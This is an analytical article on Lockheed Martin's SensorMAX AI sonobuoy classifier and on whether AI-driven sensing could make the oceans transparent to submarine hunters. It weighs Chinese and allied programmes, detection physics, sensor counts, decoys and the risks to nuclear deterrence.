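
The Navy has not announced a decision or discussed its plans. Fabey thinks SensorMAX fits Admiral Caudle's thinking on "hedge forces" tailored to missions such as anti-submarine warfare. Software that crews can adapt to a particular opponent would suit such a force, but that does not mean Caudle has set aside money for it.

By early December 2026, apparently neither the Navy nor Lockheed Martin had announced a contract for SensorMAX or a trial to follow RIMPAC. The project could still have funding, because a small project can sit inside a broader budget line. In June, Lockheed Martin received $224 million for Navy sonar systems (Singsit, 2026, *Lockheed Martin wins $224m contract for US Navy sonar system*). That award modified an existing contract and came before the RIMPAC flights, so it is not evidence that the Navy bought SensorMAX because of them.

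### One supplier for the helicopter, the buoys and the software

Lockheed Martin is in a strong position to sell SensorMAX because it already makes the aircraft. Lockheed Martin (2026) announced in January that it had delivered the Navy's 350th MH-60R. Under the $3.45 billion agreement, announced on 6 July during RIMPAC, Ultra Maritime would join Rotary and Mission Systems, the division that is modernising the helicopter's radar, according to Cushman. Lockheed Martin could then supply the helicopter, the buoys it drops and the software that interprets their sound.

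The Navy could benefit from having one supplier for both the buoy and the classifier. Engineers who design the two together might, for example, build a buoy that computes embeddings itself and sends them by radio when the link is too poor to carry sound. Faults would also be easier to resolve, because one supplier would be responsible for everything between the hydrophone and the screen.

The purchase could give Lockheed Martin less reason to make SensorMAX work well with other companies' buoys, or to help rivals' software work with its own buoys. In 2025 Ultra Maritime formed partnerships with Anduril, to develop autonomous ocean sensors, and with General Atomics, to hunt submarines from uncrewed aircraft. Both companies may now depend on a competitor for parts of those projects. Lockheed Martin declined to answer Cushman's further questions about the purchase.

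The company's claim that SensorMAX can use any acoustic sensor partly addresses this worry. Whitfield points out that the MH-60R already carries 106 boxes from 52 companies, and he told Laird, "We're not trying to capture everything and make everybody come through us." The team chose Fuse's equipment over Lockheed Martin's own, which supports his statement. But he also imagines sending data from every sensor to a laboratory that updates the models for every platform. If Lockheed Martin ran that laboratory, the Navy could buy its sensors from anyone and still depend on one company to interpret their data.

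Software that accepts every sensor gives the Navy a choice of sensors, but the Navy needs a separate guarantee that it can replace the software. The Department of War strategy calls for such a guarantee by directing managers who buy AI to insist on interfaces documented well enough for another company to connect its product without the main contractor's help. Before signing a contract, the Navy could test the documentation by giving it to a rival firm and asking the firm to run its own classifier on the MH-60R's sonobuoy feeds.

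## Whether AI will make submarines easy to find

At least six countries keep nuclear missiles on submarines so that no enemy can destroy all their weapons in a surprise attack. Britain has no other nuclear weapons of its own. Unlike attack submarines, which hunt ships and other submarines, missile submarines spend their whole patrols hiding. Their crews could still retaliate if an enemy destroyed their country's land bases, so the enemy has little reason to strike first. DW's *Could Chinese AI threaten Western submarines?* (2025) counts around 14 missile submarines in the American fleet, 16 in the Russian, at least seven in the Chinese and four each in the British and French. India also has a few.

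The first nuclear submarine, USS Nautilus, was easy to track in early exercises because its pumps and turbines made noise all the time, according to the Naval Submarine League. The US Navy then began a long programme to make its submarines quieter. By 2009 missile submarines were so quiet that a British one and a French one collided in the Atlantic. *Undersea nuclear forces* (Stefanick, 2025) cites the accident as a sign of how hard it is for nuclear submarines to detect each other.

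### The case that hiding will get harder

David Stupples, a professor of electronic engineering at City St George's, University of London, thinks that by the 2030s the oceans may be as transparent to sensors as the skies became to radar. His main argument is that a navy can afford to put hundreds of uncrewed surface craft at sea and use software to monitor all their sensors continuously. He points out that the US Navy's Sea Hunter, an uncrewed ship, has already tracked a diesel-electric submarine for long periods without human help.

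Combining sensors can also cut false alarms. Suppose two sensors each raise a false alarm in 1 per cent of ten-second windows. If their errors are unrelated, both will do so in the same window only 0.01 per cent of the time, so the software can consider fainter sounds without raising more false alarms than one sensor would. The benefit is smaller if the same freighter triggers both sensors.

With shared models, a recording from one sensor could also improve recognition on all the others. Laird contrasts this with SOSUS, the Cold War network of seabed hydrophones that the US Navy wired to analysts on shore. Newer projects instead scatter sensors across many mobile craft. Laird argues that connecting these sensors only produces more sound for somebody to interpret, and he considers SensorMAX an early answer to that problem.

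China has the most ambitious plan of this kind. *China's Undersea Strategy* (Horowitz 2026), testimony to a US congressional commission, describes a "Transparent Ocean" network with five layers: cabled seabed sensors, relay buoys, ships and aircraft, satellites, and AI software to combine the data. Rear Admiral Brookes (2026) told the same commission that China wants to control important sea areas and force opposing submarines out of them.

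China's progress is less clear. Defense One's *China’s burgeoning undersea sensor net aims to turn the ocean transparent* treats a joint exercise with Russia in August 2025 as an early demonstration of the network. In that exercise, the two navies shared tracks and sea conditions in real time. Horowitz says the system is still in research and prototyping, which seems the safer description, since ships and aircraft can share tracks even if none of the seabed layer is ready.

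Similar forecasts date back to at least 2015, when the former submariner Bryan Clark predicted that greater computing power would make submarines much easier to detect (Breaking Defense, *Transparent Sea*, 2015). An Australian team led by Roger Bradbury looked 30 years ahead and concluded that the oceans would become broadly transparent (ANU School of Cybernetics, *Will science and technology make the oceans transparent?*, 2020). Bradbury's date is still far off, and Clark's forecast is hard to check because navies keep their detection ranges secret.

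### The Chinese study

In August 2025 engineers led by Meng Hao, at the China Helicopter Research and Development Institute, published a design for an AI system that directs a submarine hunt. It combines data from helicopter-dropped sonobuoys, other underwater sensors and radar with the temperature and saltiness of the water, then recommends what the crew should do. Chen, in *AI could cut a submarine’s survival chance to 5%*, reported in the South China Morning Post that the system could leave only one submarine in 20 able to escape. (The line under the headline has this backwards, with one in 20 failing to escape.)

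The 5 per cent figure comes from computer simulations. According to DW, the system located its target in about 95 per cent of them. Chen describes the surviving submarines as escaping both detection and attack, whereas Army Recognition's *China Claims Artificial Intelligence Breakthrough Threatening the Stealth of US Nuclear Submarines* gives 95 per cent as the success rate for identifying targets. These are different results, because a crew can locate a submarine and still fail to hit it.

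A simple search model shows how much such a figure depends on the assumptions behind it. If searchers sweep an area at random for a moving submarine, the chance that it escapes is

chance of escape = e^(−swept area / total area)

where the swept area counts repeated passes over the same water. To bring the chance of escape down to 5 per cent, the searchers have to sweep three times the total area. Now suppose the real submarine is quieter than the simulated one, and the sensors detect it at only half the distance. The same search sweeps half as much water, and the chance of escape rises to 22 per cent. At a quarter of the distance it is 47 per cent. Meng's system is meant to search more cleverly than this, but it would still do worse against a quieter submarine than the one in the simulation.

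Neither DW nor Army Recognition gives the detection range, the size of the search area or the number of false contacts in the simulations. Army Recognition says the software learned to recognise decoys and evasive manoeuvres. *Only 5 percent chance of escape*, from heise online, repeats a claim that no effective defence is possible, but a simulation cannot establish this because its programmers choose which defences the submarine may try.

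Paul Schmitt, of the US Naval War College, told DW that AI could make submarine hunting more successful by sorting through large amounts of sensor data, but that expecting a fully networked system seems optimistic for now. DW suggests that the publicity may have been psychological warfare. The study is best read as a plan for a better search that its authors tested under conditions they controlled.

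### Drones in a channel

Lanternfish, a 2026 demonstration involving Australia, Britain and the United States, used real equipment in the water. The targets were medium and large underwater drones. *Anduril Tracks Underwater Threats at US Navy Lanternfish Exercise* (2026), a press release from the American defence company Anduril carried by Seapower, describes one of them moving through a channel.

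Ultra Maritime's Sea Spear, a light sonar that crews can put in place quickly, detected, tracked and classified each drone. Sea Spear passed the track to Seabed Sentry, Anduril's underwater sensor system, which sent it to Lattice, Anduril's command software. Lattice passed it to the Navy's command system. Seconds after the detection, a Navy operator saw the drone on a screen and could decide what to do about it. Anduril calls this an "operator-free alert system" because nobody had to relay the information by hand.

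The exercise is good evidence that companies can combine sensors and software from different makers into an automatic alarm. Anduril says neither company had to write custom software for the connection. Automation matters to Stupples's argument because hundreds of sensors would be useless if each needed its own operator.

It is much weaker evidence about missile submarines, because a submarine in the open Pacific can stay hundreds of kilometres from the sensors, while a vessel in a channel has to pass close to them. Anduril presents the equipment as a defence for harbours, where it expects attacks by small, cheap drones. It did not publish the detection ranges, the false alarm rate or how many drones got through.

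### How far away a quiet submarine can be detected

Eli Sanchez's *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”* (2026) examines quantum sensors, AI, sensors in space and advanced acoustics. He concludes that only AI applied to passive sonar improves detection, and that the improvement is gradual. He thinks it highly unlikely that any of these technologies will threaten missile submarines in the coming decades.

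Stefanick, who worked on undersea warfare for decades before joining the Brookings Institution, similarly argues that better processing cannot fully make up for quieter submarines and noisier seas, because weak signals must still be distinguished from false alarms and sound still fluctuates as it travels through water.

Submarines may not get much quieter, however. Clark, now at the Hudson Institute, said in *Rewriting the Rules of Submarine Stealth* (2024) that physics and mechanical engineering made further noise reductions hard to achieve, and that those still possible would be too expensive. Stefanick partly agrees, since he expects new designs to reduce detection range only slightly over the next 20 years. China has more room to improve than the United States because its submarines are probably noisier. If submarines stop getting quieter and software keeps improving, detection ranges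 could start to grow again, though from a very low level.

Navies can also use active sonar, which can detect silent submarines by bouncing pulses of sound off them. If a pulse loses 60 decibels on the way to the submarine, the echo loses about another 60 on the way back. The submarine's crew only need to hear the pulse arrive, so they can usually detect the hunter from much farther away than the hunter can detect them, and turn away.

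Stupples puts some hope in sensors that do not rely on sound. He writes that quantum magnetometers could in theory detect a steel hull tens of kilometres away. A hull's magnetic field weakens with roughly the cube of distance, so extending a detector's range from 1 kilometre to 10 means detecting a field about a thousand times weaker amid natural variations in the Earth's field. Horowitz describes Chinese tests of a quantum magnetometer carried by a drone, but says the method would need a huge sensor network in places such as the Taiwan Strait. Radar satellites can sometimes detect a submarine's effects on the sea surface, but Stefanick knows of no evidence that they can reliably find a submarine that is deep and slow.

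### How many sensors it would take

Stefanick estimates that American missile submarines can operate in tens of millions of square kilometres of ocean. Even if the area were only 10 million square kilometres, a helicopter's eight buoys would cover about one part in 400,000 of it, or 25 square kilometres, at the earlier example's detection range of 1,000 metres. Covering all of it would take more than three million buoys, and a sonobuoy's battery lasts only hours. With a detection range of 10 kilometres, it would still take about 32,000 sensors.

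A strait takes far fewer sensors to cover than the open ocean. The Miyako Strait, which Chinese submarines use to reach the Philippine Sea, is about 250 kilometres wide. A single line of 125 sensors could cover it if each had a range of 1 kilometre, or 13 if each had a range of 10. This is why Cote (2019), in *Invisible nuclear-armed submarines, or transparent oceans?*, wrote that the answer depends on whose submarines they are, who is hunting them and where. American missile submarines go straight into the open ocean, while Chinese and Russian ones mostly stay in protected seas near home, known as bastions. They do so partly because they would have to pass American allies to reach the open ocean.

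Moving sensors can search an area without covering all of it at once. A hypothetical underwater drone that travels at 10 kilometres an hour and detects submarines within 5 kilometres sweeps 100 square kilometres an hour. By the search formula, one such drone would need almost three and a half years for a 95 per cent chance of finding a submarine in a million square kilometres. Twenty drones would need about two months, if they never broke down or had to return to recharge. A navy could afford that for one sea, but doing the same across an ocean would be far more expensive.

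Horowitz expects China to build many such drones, because it has more shipbuilding capacity than the United States and is more willing to use imperfect equipment. The American record supports part of his argument. Government auditors cited in *Underwater arms race puts US naval supremacy at risk* (O'Connor, 2026) say the Orca, a large underwater drone made by Boeing, is about five years late.

More sensors also produce more false alarms. If 10,000 sensors each made a decision every ten seconds with a false alarm rate of 0.01 per cent, the strictest setting in the earlier example, together they would raise 360 false alarms an hour. Software could dismiss many of these by comparing neighbouring sensors, but only where the sensors are close enough to pick up the same sound, which again requires more sensors.

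### Keeping track of a submarine

A country planning to destroy another's missile submarines has to know where they are when the war starts. A brief detection is soon out of date, because a submarine moving at 5 knots could be anywhere in a circle of 2,800 square nautical miles after six hours, and 45,000 after a day.

Software joins successive detections into a track. False alarms are particularly harmful to tracking because a chance series of them can look just like a moving submarine. Stefanick cites theoretical work showing that a tracking program can lose its target altogether once false alarms become too dense, even with unlimited computing power. A classifier that rejected more of the false alarms could solve that problem.

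The alternative is to follow the submarine from close behind. American attack submarines did this to Soviet missile submarines during the Cold War, and Admiral David Jeremiah, a former commander of the Pacific Fleet, later said the Navy could "know exactly where they were". The Navy's submarines were quieter than the Soviets', and it had 96 attack submarines in the Atlantic and Pacific in 1985, compared with 50 in 2022. Maintenance delays keep many of the current 50 from deploying, according to the Hoover Institution's *Submarines*.

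Stefanick doubts that drones will take over the job of following submarines in the next decade or two. A lone follower using passive sonar has to keep changing course to work out how far away its target is, so it needs to be faster than the target. It also has to keep going for the whole patrol, which commonly lasts more than two months. The ranges and speeds in Horowitz's testimony imply that Australia's Ghost Shark drone could run for about five days and the Orca for about 33. Both would last longer at lower speeds, and China is testing drones 40 metres long with a claimed range of 18,500 kilometres. Endurance may therefore be the easiest of these obstacles to overcome, but a long-range drone would still have to stay quiet and keep close to its target for weeks.

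### Getting the data out of the water

Radio barely penetrates seawater, so a submerged drone has to surface, use a cable or send its message as sound. Sound takes over a minute to travel 100 kilometres, carries little data and can give the sender away. Bruce Jones of Brookings told O'Connor that physics limits "how far, how fast, and how much you can communicate" with a distant underwater drone. Brookings' *AI below the waterline* (2026), which Jones wrote with David Victor, concludes that the seas remain far from transparent for now. Despite his worries about China, Horowitz also thinks AI is unlikely to make the seas transparent, because communicating under water is difficult.

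Short contact reports like the Wave Glider's reduce the problem, but a submarine might be too quiet for any single sensor to report. To find it, a computer would have to combine the raw sound from several sensors, which Stefanick notes puts much heavier demands on the network. The quietest submarines most need this method, so they are also the hardest to find over a slow link.

Cables avoid this, and China's plan relies on them for its seabed layer. They work best near home, where ships can lay, guard and repair them. Stupples says that light sent through ordinary internet cables can also detect tiny vibrations, which might turn a cable across an ocean into a long microphone. A submarine would still be detectable only near the cable, and its crew could look up the cable's route on a chart.

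Engineers are also working on wireless links. At RIMPAC, Australia tested an acoustic relay called Rock Lobster alongside several uncrewed craft, according to Majumdar's *Australia, US test undersea unmanned and communications capabilities*. The Australian defence department did not say how much data the relay could carry or how far. Those figures would show whether Jones's objection is weakening.

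### Decoys, noise and AI on the submarine's side

Submarine crews can use AI as well. Wong's *PLA Navy drill uses AI to trim warship's magnetic field* cites state media reports that AI made the process of reducing a frigate's magnetic field 60 per cent more efficient in a Chinese naval drill. The navy expects submarines to benefit too. The figure refers to the efficiency of the process, not to how much weaker the field became.

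AI could also generate convincing fake submarine sounds. Stefanick thinks this would improve decoys more than revolutionize them, because they can already play recordings of real submarines. Clark, who told The Washington Times (2023) that "stealth alone won't be enough," wants to go further and surround American submarines in enemy waters with noisy drones.

Hunters are training software to recognise such tricks. The Defense Post's *China’s AI Torpedo Tech Claims to See Through Submarine Decoys* reports that a Chinese torpedo system told submarines from decoys with an average accuracy of 92.2 per cent in early tests. If the system were equally accurate on both and faced one submarine among nine decoys, it would identify the submarine 92 per cent of the time but also mistake an average of 0.7 decoys for submarines. Only 57 per cent of the contacts it called submarines would be real. The submarine's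 side can lower that share further by releasing more decoys, as long as decoys stay cheaper than torpedoes.

### What SensorMAX changes

SensorMAX speeds up recognition where a crew has already laid sonobuoys. That bears on some parts of the dispute much more than others:

| Point in dispute | What software like SensorMAX could change |
|---|---|
| Detection range | It may let crews recognise fainter sounds, but nobody has published by how much |
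| Number of sensors | It lets one crew watch more buoys, but does not put more in the water |
| Communications | Its small classifiers are easy to send, but combining faint sounds from many sensors still takes a fast link |
| Decoys | Operators can retrain it quickly once they know that a sound is a decoy |

Retraining also requires a recording of the submarine, and missile submarine crews try never to be recorded. A navy can record its own submarines freely, but they may not sound like an opponent's. Retraining in flight is therefore most useful against submarines that hunters already meet fairly often.

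Those are mainly attack submarines, which have to approach ships or enemy coasts to do their work. SensorMAX could help an MH-60R crew find a Chinese attack submarine near an American carrier. Similar Chinese software, using data from helicopters and seabed sensors, could make the Taiwan Strait more dangerous for American attack submarines. Horowitz's warning is mostly about waters like these. To threaten an American missile submarine in the middle of the Pacific, China would first need a ship or aircraft within reach and a good idea of where to drop the buoys.

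### What better detection could do to nuclear deterrence

Better detection could make nuclear war more likely even if no one sank a submarine. A government that thought an enemy had found its missile submarines might expect to lose them at the start of a war. It might build more missiles as insurance, and in a crisis it might fire early or let captains launch on their own authority. The enemy would see these preparations and have more reason to strike first.

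The belief that AI will make submarines easy to find can be dangerous even if it is false. Stefanick says a country has to be confident that its submarines would survive and has to convince its opponents of this too. A headline giving submarines a 5 per cent chance of survival could weaken that confidence even if the simulation behind it was unrealistic.

One reply is that a disarming attack has to find nearly every submarine at once. If ten are at sea and the attacker has a 95 per cent chance of locating each, independently of the others, the chance of locating all ten is only 60 per cent. Few leaders would risk retaliation against their cities on those odds. The reply is weaker for Britain or France, which may have only one submarine at sea. The chances also might not be independent, because a single breakthrough in sensors could expose a whole class of submarines.

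Stefanick also argues that new sensors will protect missile submarines more than they threaten them. A hunter who enters a bastion has to search for a long time, and the defenders' sensors get another chance to find the hunter every hour. If the defenders are three times as likely to find the hunter in a given hour as the hunter is to find the missile submarine, they will find the hunter first three times out of four. They can improve those odds by adding sensors close to home, where they can use cables and their own aircraft. Software like SensorMAX would help them too, since helicopters are much safer over waters their own side controls.

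It is somewhat reassuring that deterrence held during the Cold War even while American submarines were trailing Soviet ones. But the Soviet Union also had a large force of missiles on land, so its experience is weak evidence about a country that depends on submarines alone. Stupples thinks making submarines easier to find could even be stabilising if it made surprise attacks harder, but he considers a destabilising race to restore secrecy just as possible.

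Governments could try to restrict the technology. The Center for Maritime Strategy's *Unmanned Vessels Threaten to Undermine the Sea-Based Deterrent* argues that export controls and agreed rules of conduct would not be enough on their own, citing the experience with aerial drones. Software would probably be even harder to control, because much of the research on recognising ships is already public.

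Ordinary anti-submarine warfare poses a more immediate danger. China's attack submarines and missile submarines can operate in the same waters, so an American crew hunting attack submarines might find or sink a missile submarine by mistake, and Chinese leaders might think an attack on their nuclear forces had begun. Stefanick cites a proposal by the scholar David Logan that the United States consider limiting its operations against Chinese missile submarines for this reason, even if doing so brings some military disadvantage. Such a limit would work only if crews could tell the two kinds of submarine apart, and nobody appears to have published a test of whether a classifier can do that.
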